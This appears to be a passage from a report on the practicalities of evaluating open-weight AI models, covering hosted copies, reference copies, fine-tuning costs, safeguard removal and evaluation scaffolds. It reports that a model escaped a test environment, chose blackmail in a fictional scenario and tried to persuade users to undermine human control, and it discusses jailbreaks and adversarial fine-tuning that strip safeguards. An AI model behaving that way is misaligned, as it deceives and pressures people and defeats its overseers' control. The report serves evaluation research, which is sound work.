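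A host could also pass a test without treating all prompts the same way. If it recognised the test prompts, it could send them to a faithful copy of the model and everything else to a cheaper one, which is why the rank-based test avoids unusual prompts. A test built on encyclopedia articles and everyday chat could also miss a filter that acts only on questions about weapons. A safety evaluator should therefore include some test prompts on the subject being evaluated.

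The largest expense is usually the reference copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* lacks samples from the weights of its largest model because of that model's size. It therefore shows how far the model's hosts differed from one another, but not which of them matched the weights.

For Kimi K3, renting the eight-B300 node priced earlier for six hours would cost about $520. An evaluator could use that time to compare a host's outputs with the rented server's, then run a long test through the host's cheaper API. Repeating the comparison at the end would help catch any change the host made in between.

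If one well-equipped group published reference results for each new model, the cost would fall further, and anyone could check a host for a few dollars. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) describes a method that stores the reference model's typical answers to five prompts and compares them with 250 answers from a host. If each answer ran to 500 tokens, the 250 answers would cost under $2 even at $15 per million tokens. The method detected most substitutions among 240 pairings of 16 models, but it sometimes rejected the correct model after a change in configuration.

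However, the group that runs the reference copy has to set it up correctly. An evaluator who had used vLLM's first copy of Kimi K2 as the reference would have concluded that Moonshot's own API was serving the wrong model.

### CAISI's own servers

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, avoids hosting companies for most of its work on open-weight models. For its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud H200 and B200 GPUs with the developer's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up.

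For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. It chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit one because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to users. This time it reproduced the developer's scores on both GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, partly to confirm that quantization had not seriously reduced the model's performance.

Reproducing a known score is a cheap way to catch large faults. It would probably have caught Azure's reasoning error, which lowered the AIME score by four problems out of 30. Smaller faults could go unnoticed. CAISI's GPQA score for GLM-5.2 has a standard error of two points, so a three-point loss would be hard to tell from chance. Neither benchmark tests tool calls, which every agent test depends on and which caused most of the trouble with Kimi K2. The method also relies on the developer reporting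 its own scores accurately.

CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's API, DeepSeek's API or a third-party host may give different results from its own, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". It tested the open models without added filters, as they would behave if someone downloaded and ran them, and tested the American closed models' safeguards with their filters on. The comparison is more useful for judging the risk from a criminal with a private copy than for predicting what an ordinary user of Z.ai's own service would experience.

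### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while the weights were still private, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They say they ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of the specifics of the model's "hosting setup" (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They do not explain what those specifics were, who ran the model or what hardware it ran on.

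The institutes may not have wanted to send private test material through somebody else's servers, but their choice of tests doesn't fit this explanation well. They used AISI's cyber range but reported no result on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public. The reason could also have been cost, speed limits or unreliable access.

In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average within 100 million tokens, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

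Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which leaves its true success rate very uncertain. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to about 45%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the model would succeed at least once in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the model would succeed no more than once only 2.5% of the time.

The evidence that Kimi K3 trails the leaders is stronger. If it were as good as the model with seven successes, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 2% of the time. For the model with six successes, it would occur about 6% of the time. The averages of 17 and 28.5 steps also suggest that Kimi K3 trails.

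The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber capability. They based its position on ExploitBench alone, and every other model's on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. ExploitBench's 41 tasks all involve turning known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval, but this can't fully account for untested skills.

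Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's own report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The assessment supports the claim that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits and worse than the leading American models, but not a precise estimate of how far behind those models it was in hacking generally.

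UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights came out. The institutes updated their joint assessment on 12 August, about two weeks after the release, but it is still based on the selective set of tests. UK AISI's blog listed no further test of Kimi K3 by late November. The news page of NIST, CAISI's parent body, listed none by early December, although it had an item on GLM-5.3. The institutes may have run unpublished tests.

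Private evaluators have published some results since the weights came out. For example, a security firm reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most useful for judging hosts because it tested the model through two of them. Moonshot's copy had reasoning switched on and a filter in front of it. The copy at Together, a third-party host, used the official weights with reasoning off and no such filter.

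| Measure | Moonshot's copy | Together's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score under pressure (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The gap in refusals of harmless prompts comes from the filter, since Moonshot's copy returned an empty reply to most of those prompts. An evaluator who had tested only that copy could have reported that Kimi K3 was far too cautious. The other gaps are harder to explain because host, filter and reasoning mode all changed together. Reasoning might have made the model more honest, or the filter might have hidden its worst answers. A third test, of Together's copy with reasoning on, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

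Agarwal worked alone, and the refusal figures in the audit's appendix are hard to reconcile with those in its main text. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding that much of the refusal came from outside the model. Agarwal also faced a different risk of hosted services when OpenAI, whose model graded some of the answers, revoked his access over the biology questions.

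In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest Kimi model, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The July assessment can't confirm that claim because it covered an earlier model.

### Keeping the questions secret

The developer's own API is often the most faithful hosted copy of a model, but using it gives the test questions to the company being evaluated. Moonshot or DeepSeek could store them and train its next model on them. A third-party host that promises not to keep data reduces this risk, but its copy may be worse. A worse copy would lower the model's score on private questions, and evaluators could mistake the low score for a sign that the developer trained the model on the answers to public ones.

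DeepSeek's published scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with American models about two months older. CAISI, whose tests included private ones, put it level with a model about eight months older. V4 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA Diamond test, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private programming test.

CAISI ran all the tests on its own servers, so it is much harder to blame hosting for the gap on the private test, PortBench, than if it had used a third-party host. A tool-call fault could still lower the PortBench score without affecting GPQA, but a serious one should also have lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that uses tools. V4 Pro scored 74% on that test, close to Opus 4.6's 79%. More likely, V4 Pro is weaker at the kind of work PortBench tests, or its scores on public tests overstate its ability.

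How much an evaluator should pay for secrecy depends on what the questions would cost to replace. Public benchmarks don't need secrecy. For a test built on an unpublished software flaw worth at least $50,000, renting the B300 node for a week at a total of $14,609 is a cheap way to protect it. Many evaluations fall between these extremes, and their owners can run public tasks through an API and rent GPUs for a day or two to run the private ones. Running some of the same public questions on both the API and the rented GPUs would show whether the results are comparable.

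### When a hosted API is the better choice

The most obvious argument for hosted APIs is their lower cost. A university group that can't afford to run a model faithfully may still learn from an imperfect hosted copy if its bias or refusal tests look for large differences. An evaluator with little engineering experience may well also get higher fidelity from a good host than from their own server, since many hosts ran Kimi K2 far better than vLLM's engineer did at first.

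Many people use hosted copies. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice should test the service with its filters and hidden instructions in place. Refusing 70% of harmless prompts was a property of Moonshot's service, though not of the weights. The evaluator should report the host, version, settings and dates, and count blocked or empty replies separately from the model's own refusals.

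Testing quickly matters most before the weights are public. Kimi K3 was available for 11 days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing its weights, and during that time outsiders without private access to them could test the model only through a host. The joint assessment was narrow and did not explain how the model was hosted, but it appeared while Moonshot could still have delayed the release. Moonshot could not have recalled the weights in response to a more thorough test a month later.

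## Tests that need the weights themselves

Outsiders who tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out could not measure what it would do once someone had changed it.

In modification tests, evaluators change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, and then test it. Casper and colleagues also list steering (altering the model's intermediate values, called activations, while it runs), editing particular weights, and pruning (deleting some of them). In internal analysis, evaluators study the activations to find out how the model arrives at an answer.

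### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can choose among many versions of it, including the original:

*worst-case harm = the highest harm(m) over every modification m that an attacker can afford*

An attacker who has the weights can use the model as released or modify it first, so they can always do at least as much harm as the released model allows. A prompt test covers only the unmodified model and therefore gives a lower bound on the risk. Since the developer cannot recall the weights, attackers will always be able to modify them.

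Modification tests also give lower bounds, though usually tighter ones. An extra test can raise the estimate but never reduce it. One successful attempt shows that the model can be made dangerous, but after a failed attempt, a different dataset or a longer run might still succeed.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. Evaluators can test for this by fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose and checking whether it still refuses requests it refused before.

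According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tampering defences often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because each step usually processes a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps is 9,600 examples. Casper and colleagues also complain that the field has no common measure of tampering, with researchers counting tokens, steps, compute or effort.

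### What CAISI left out

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much a well-equipped evaluator can leave untested. CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

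All these results describe the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI tested no version without the built-in safeguards, so it called its safeguard results a lower bound. It already had the weights running on rented GPUs, so lack of access doesn't explain the omission, and the assessment gives no other reason.

The omission matters less for exploit building, where GLM-5.2's compliance with requests suggests that refusals did little to lower its score. The biology results are harder to interpret because they measure whether the model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were accurate. A version that never refused might give useful answers or confidently wrong ones.

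Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues note that training on a few examples, or letting a model reason for longer, has made some models far more capable than advertised. CAISI's capability scores are therefore also lower bounds on what a determined user could get from GLM-5.2.

### How much research needs weights

Miller and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied research papers and identified 258 that needed model weights. Of these, 67% involved fine-tuning a model, 27% examining its internals, 27% compressing it, and 16% modifying it in some other way. The percentages overlap because many papers involved several of these.

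The 258 came from 557 papers that named an open model in the title or abstract. That 46% is not a reliable estimate of how much research on open models needs weights, because Miller and colleagues discarded papers that only prompted a model, and many others mentioned one without using it. They also started from the most cited papers, mostly in computer science. The study is better evidence of the variety of work that weights make possible than of how common that work is.

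Some of that work bears directly on safety. In one paper, researchers changed single layers of a model and found that even minor edits could make it give harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers identified layers critical to refusing harmful requests and edited them to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

The fine-tuning services that developers offer for closed models are a poor substitute for access to the weights. OpenAI's service, which Miller and colleagues used as their baseline, accepted a training file of at most 512 megabytes and a few settings. It reported only the model's error and accuracy during training. Miller and colleagues found no examples of closed-model fine-tuning in their initial sample of closed-model research, and a targeted search found only eight papers that included it.

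### Memory for full and adapter fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model. For each training example, the software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. These values are called gradients. An optimizer then uses them to update the weights. Adam, the most common one, keeps two running averages for each weight, and the software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weight as well:

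*memory for full fine-tuning = parameters × (2 bytes for the weight + 2 for the gradient + 12 for the optimizer state and precise copy)*

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, eight times as much as the 16-bit weights alone. Training also has to keep the activations from each layer until it has calculated the gradients, and these take more memory for longer texts. Lower precision and optimizers that store less data reduce the total.

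Adapter methods avoid most of this cost. The best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones beside them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces *W* with:

*W + BA*

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r*, called the rank, is small. Only *A* and *B* need gradients and optimizer state, so the number of trained parameters falls from *d* × *k* to *r* × (*d* + *k*). For a square matrix of width 7,168 (Kimi K3's internal width) and a rank of 32, the new number is 0.9% of the original.

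The table applies these formulas to two open-weight models, with adapters equal to 1% of each model's parameters. It leaves out activations.

| Task | Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion parameters) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights at 16 bits | 54 GB | 5,600 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 432 GB | 44,800 GB |
| Adapter, original weights at 16 bits | 58 GB | 6,048 GB |
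| Adapter, original weights at 4 bits | 18 GB | 1,848 GB |

One node of eight H100s could fully fine-tune the Qwen model for about $24 an hour at the late-November price. A single H100, at $2.95 an hour, would be enough to train an adapter on short texts.

Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take at least 156 B300 GPUs. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce that number, because the optimizer keeps state for every expert, however rarely the router selects it. Renting the GPUs as 20 nodes would cost about $1,740 an hour, or $41,700 a day, and an evaluator might not find that many at short notice. Training an adapter with the original weights at 16 bits would take three B300 nodes, at $261 an hour. With the weights at 4 bits, it might fit on one node, at $87 an hour, if the training software supports the format and the texts are short.

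These figures also help explain why most of the models in CSET's sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. By the same formula, full fine-tuning takes 112 GB (two H100s) for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,120 GB (two nodes of H100s) for a 70-billion-parameter model.

An adapter can change a model in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can, so a failed attempt with one is weaker evidence that the model resists tampering, though a successful attempt is just as conclusive. Casper and colleagues cite work in which low-rank changes were enough to impair a model's safety, so an evaluator with little money can reasonably start with adapters.

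The number of runs matters as much as the size of each one. Casper and colleagues report that the contents of the training data strongly affect the result, and that a safeguard can survive one kind of attack but fail against another. An evaluator who can afford either one full fine-tuning run or many adapter runs will usually learn more from the adapter runs.

### Renting fine-tuning by the token

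Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, removes the need to rent a cluster. Customers send training data and instructions, and Tinker trains a LoRA adapter on its own GPUs. Because LoRA doesn't change the original weights, several projects can share one copy of them, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explains. A customer therefore doesn't pay for a whole node while fixing a bug.

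Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists these prices for some of the open-weight models on Tinker:

| Model | Total parameters | Longest text (tokens) | Training, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 32,000 | $0.74 | $0.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 256,000 | $7.46 | $5.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 256,000 | $14.58 | $12.15 |
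| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 256,000 | $32.00 | $25.00 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 100 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but costs only 4.3 times as much to train on Tinker, because the service prices mixture-of-experts models by the number of parameters they use per token.

Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on 10 million tokens would cost $320. Generating 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each from the trained model would add $125. Twenty variations of the experiment would cost $8,900, plus a small charge for input tokens. Many volunteers couldn't afford that, but it would pay for only about five hours on the 20-node cluster.

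Training an adapter on Tinker may not be cheaper than renting three B300 nodes. To match Tinker's $320 training price, those nodes would have to process 10 million tokens in about 74 minutes, or about 2,300 tokens per second. A well-configured cluster could probably go faster, because training processes all the tokens of a text at once instead of generating them one by one. Tinker saves money mainly because evaluators don't have to configure a cluster or pay for it while it sits idle.

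The choice of models is a more serious limit. Government institutes have tested Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Tinker offers none of the three, only related models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. It also dropped Kimi K2 Thinking and Llama 3.3 70B in June 2026 and Kimi K2.5 in July. Tinker was supposed to save evaluators from downloading weights and finding GPUs, but anyone who used one of these older models can now repeat the experiment only by doing both.

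### Restrictions on safety testing

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on open-weight models. At the prices above, $50,000 would pay for about 110 runs of the Kimi experiment. The company wants projects that estimate the most harm a model could do after release, and it recommends adversarial fine-tuning to test whether a dangerous ability is absent or suppressed.

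However, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) contain no exemption for this work. They prohibit any use that the company, at its sole discretion, considers "harmful or objectionable". They also let the company monitor customers' use, remove models and suspend accounts. An evaluator who trains a model on harmful examples could lose access halfway through, even if the research is what the grants are for. The terms also forbid "benchmarking" of the service, which might rule out checking whether Tinker's copy of a model behaves like the original.

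Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) exclude government employees, except those at accredited academic institutions, so staff at CAISI could not apply. Grant recipients need the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it.

Running the weights on rented GPUs avoids the service terms but not necessarily the model's licence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's Inkling models, even on someone else's hardware. It forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" their built-in measures. The wording is ambiguous and may ban such attempts outright or only when their purpose is to produce prohibited content. The policy has no general exception for safety tests, though the company can agree to other terms in writing.

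Such a clause hinders evaluators more than attackers. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A university's lawyers are more likely to take the wording seriously. An evaluator planning a modification test should get written permission that names the test.

### Looking inside a model remotely

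Recording activations takes less memory than training because it needs no optimizer state. Some methods also calculate gradients to see which activations affected an answer most, which takes more memory. The main requirement is software that exposes the activations. A hosted API normally returns only text, and fast inference engines normally discard activations immediately after using them.

Storing the data can also be a problem. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers at every layer. Saving all of these at 16 bits per number takes about 4.1 megabytes per token, or 4.1 terabytes for a million tokens. Researchers usually save only a few layers or have the server calculate a summary.

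The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models for this purpose. Its software, NNsight, extends PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and NNsight sends it to NDIF to run. The experiment can read activations and change them partway through a calculation, so researchers can test whether an activation causes a behaviour or only accompanies it.

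NDIF keeps models loaded and shares them among users. A job can take a fraction of a second, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and costs the researcher nothing. A researcher running Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits on their own would have to rent a node of eight H200s at about $52 an hour, and would pay for the set-up time too.

Access depends partly on where a researcher works. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all its models as open for public use, but according to *The Fabric*, only people with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded computing. Researchers with neither can use NNsight for free, but they need their own hardware to run it.

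The models are also older than the ones that most need testing. NDIF's introductory pages name several sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 models and gpt-oss-20b, all from 2024 or 2025. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can have other models deployed on demand. But one user's run of Kimi K3 occupied sixteen H200s across two nodes, and a shared academic cluster may not be able to spare that many for one model.

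### Testing a smaller model instead

An evaluator who can't afford to train the largest model in a family may be able to afford a smaller one. On Tinker, training Qwen3.5-4B costs $0.74 per million tokens and Qwen3.5-9B costs $1.46, compared with $6.60 for the 397-billion-parameter version. Whether the smaller model's results apply to the larger one depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Models compared to measure the effect of size should share an architecture, similar training data and the same safety training. Otherwise, a difference between them may have nothing to do with size. The two small Qwen models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, while the largest is a mixture of experts. Tinker has no smaller version of Kimi K3.1 Pro from the same generation.

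The small model must also be able to do the task. If a 9-billion-parameter model fails every exploit task both before and after modification, it may have kept its safeguards, or it may never have had the skill. The large model may have the skill, so evaluators can't infer from this result what it would do without safeguards.

Finally, the effect has to change predictably with size. Two models can't establish a trend, because a straight line fits any two points. Three or more sizes can show whether a line still fits within the tested range, but a new ability may still appear beyond that range.

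Smaller models are good stand-ins for larger ones when testing whether safeguards can be removed at all. The Waterloo project defeated the safeguards in all 21 models it tried, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. An evaluator who removes a small model's safeguards has little reason to expect those of a larger model from the same developer to hold.

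Smaller models are a much worse guide to what a larger model can do once modified. Larger models are often more capable, and the danger depends on that capability. Defences that work on smaller models, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, may also not work on larger ones. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also a test in which one form of it did not work for gpt-oss. They suspect that details of the method made the difference, so these results don't isolate the effect of model size. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

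Thinking Machines Lab treats forecasting safety measurements from smaller training runs as an unsolved problem. In its grant announcement, the lab asks which measurements can be forecast this way and where the forecasts fail.

Small models are most useful for deciding which experiments to run on the large one. Training 20 variations on Qwen3.5-9B, at 10 million tokens each, would cost about $293, and repeating the three most effective on the 397-billion-parameter model would add $198. Running all 20 on the large model would cost $1,320. The variation that works best on the large model may have done badly on the small one, so the evaluator should include one or two of the apparent failures in the second round. They should also write down what they expect the large model to do before they test it. If the forecast is wrong, the small model does not predict the large one's behavior well in this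 family, and they will need to spend the rest of the budget on the large one.

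## Official evaluation tools and more convenient ones

Two groups can run the same weights on the same GPUs and still publish different scores because they use different software to present the questions and run the agent. Official tools are the ones a benchmark's or model's developers specify. Convenient tools are general-purpose software that is quicker or cheaper to use but may depart from those specifications. An evaluator must choose between them at three layers.

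| Layer | Canonical choice | Convenient choice |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark harness | The code, tasks and scoring rule that the benchmark's authors published | One framework that runs many benchmarks |
| Agent scaffold | The benchmark's own agent program, or the product the model's developer offers | One simple agent for every model |
| Prompt format and sampling | The prompt, temperature and reasoning setting that the model's developer recommends | The framework's defaults |

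Many papers call the scaffold a "harness", including several cited below.

### When official instructions conflict

A benchmark's official settings may differ from those a model's developer recommends. For example, Z.ai recommends its own prompt for testing GLM-5.2 on mathematics. An evaluator who uses it follows the developer's instructions but no longer gives every model the same prompt.

Benchmarks also differ in which scaffolds they use. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe two hacking benchmarks on which their employer, Anthropic, tested its models. ExploitBench runs every model in the same scaffold, with a limit of 300 turns. ExploitGym runs each model in the scaffold its developer recommends, such as Claude Code for Claude, with a limit of two hours. An evaluator who uses one scaffold for both benchmarks will depart from ExploitGym's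 official method.

The two-hour limit also favours evaluators with fast hardware. The sixteen H200s that ran Kimi K3 at 17 tokens per second would produce at most 122,000 tokens in a two-hour attempt, compared with 799,000 at the 111 tokens per second vLLM measured on newer GPUs. Lee and Brumley (2026) limited turns in *ExploitBench* for this reason, and note that the number of turns models completed in ExploitGym's two hours varied about eightfold.

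### What a shared framework saves, and what a port changes

Three frameworks appear often in published evaluations: Inspect from UK AISI, the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, and HELM from Stanford. Each lets an evaluator run many benchmarks without writing new code for every combination of benchmark and model.

Generality Labs' *ExploitBench* is a version of the benchmark for Inspect. Lee and Brumley wrote about 1,300 lines of code to run the agent, whereas the Inspect version uses the framework's agent. It also retries failed API calls and runs the model's code in a container with no network access. The evaluator can test another model by changing one option. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up one benchmark takes a week's work, which gives a rough idea of the time this could save.

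Inspect also logs how many tokens each model uses. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks, includes a toolkit that converts these logs to dollars using a fixed price list, so later price cuts don't distort comparisons. *AstaBench* also labels each result by whether the agent used the benchmark's standard tools.

Moving a benchmark into a framework is called porting, and it can change the test even when the name stays the same. In its newsletter Gradient Updates, Epoch AI compared four libraries that run GPQA Diamond and found that each words the instructions differently. The LM Evaluation Harness uses a default temperature of 0 for models behind an API, two libraries use 0.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss code uses 1.0. Such defaults can matter a great deal; DeepSWE-preview, for example, lost 11 points in one scaffold at a temperature of zero.

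The set of tasks may change too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI ran only 477 of them for o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with the software environments, and CAISI lists 489. A port may also calculate the score differently. For the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, CAISI reports the average across tasks, while the benchmark's creators combine task scores in a different way.

Even the handling of failed runs can change a score by several points. Generality Labs' port has two main configurations. The one meant to resemble the original benchmark gives a zero to an agent that finishes without submitting anything for grading, while the recommended one counts the run as an error. A model that averages 24% on 31 of the 41 bugs and submits nothing on the other ten scores 18% if those ten count as zeros and 24% if the evaluator leaves them out. The recommended setting keeps server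 crashes from lowering a model's score, but it also counts refusals as errors, and a safety evaluator will want to count refusals separately.

### How much prompts and scaffolds change scores

On simple question sets, prompts now matter less than they used to. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, a spread that wide could be due to chance.

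CAISI's mathematics results for GLM-5.2 are an exception. They were 5–10% lower without Z.ai's prompt, which instructs the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score on separate labelled lines. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one competition set and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97.1%, so a 5% drop would have put GLM-5.2 behind. CAISI doesn't say whether the prompt improved the model's reasoning or just made its answers easier to grade. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro match those it had published before GLM-5.2 came out, so it probably tested V4 Pro without the prompt.

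The format of the API request can also affect scores. Most hosts accept OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which makes it convenient for testing many models. But according to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between that format and its own.

Scaffolds usually have larger effects than prompts. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, which were 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

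CAISI runs most of its agent tests in Inspect's basic agent, and says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It puts this down to differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget, without measuring how much each contributes. Its budgets are hard to compare with anyone else's because it counts tokens by weight:

*weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens*

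An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and processes 10 million input tokens, 200,000 of them new and the rest repeated, uses 346,000 weighted tokens. That is within CAISI's weighted limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, but would exceed an unweighted limit of 10 million.

The best recent test on open-weight models found smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If agents solve about half the tasks, these shares correspond to a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 points between models. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

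Epoch AI believes that weaker models depend more on the scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven scaffolds, partly supports this. On one measure of success, the scores of models with lower averages varied more between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73), but on another there was almost no relationship (+0.16).

How much the choice of scaffold affects model rankings also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures whether different scaffolds rank the same models in a similar order. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which uses scientific code, and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites. Both estimates are imprecise, especially the lower one, whose 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.58. Still, an evaluator should be wary of ranking models on web tasks with only one scaffold.

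### How much they change the bill

The choice of scaffold affects token use more than it affects scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold that stops any command after 30 seconds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between scaffolds, while the same model's success rate changed by at most eight percentage points.

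The Exgentic project found a similar spread in dollars. It compared five agent designs, each with five models, on six benchmarks, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the experiment cost $22,000 and that the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The article treats this result as evidence about scaffolds, but differences in model prices may account for part of the spread. Vats and Golev's figure is better evidence about scaffolds because it counts tokens, not dollars.

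Convenient services can also make evaluations more expensive. When Lee and Brumley sent requests directly to each model's provider, about 99% reused cached text, compared with none when they used a broker. Sending requests directly halved the cost per run without changing the scores.

### The arguments for each

Official tools let an evaluator check a developer's claims. If an evaluator uses its own scaffold and gets a score six points below the developer's, nobody can tell whether the developer exaggerated or the scaffold lowered the score.

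They may also test the model more fairly. AISI says its common set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the set-up to them. In a safety test, underestimating a model is usually worse than overestimating it, because attackers can use whatever scaffold works best. In Lee and Brumley's experiments, GPT-5.5 never ran arbitrary code on the target in the standard scaffold, but it did so on one bug in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, at about a fifth of the cost per run.

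The main argument for one shared tool is that it makes models easier to compare. CAISI keeps the scaffold and the weighted token budget the same for every model on a benchmark, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. Tuning the scaffold for each model favours whichever model gets the most tuning, and Epoch AI warns that it can turn into optimising for the test itself. A shared tool also costs less to maintain, and it is easier to audit because a reviewer who has learned to read one kind of log can check every result.

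However, using the same scaffold doesn't affect all models equally. Mini-swe-agent doubled Kimi K3's token use compared with Pi, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold. A tight token limit in mini-swe-agent would therefore handicap Kimi K3 in a way it wouldn't handicap GLM-5.3.

A developer's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model, either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found that the developer's own scaffold had an advantage in some settings but not in others. For instance, Kimi did well in openJiuwen, a scaffold that catches the kinds of errors Kimi tends to make.

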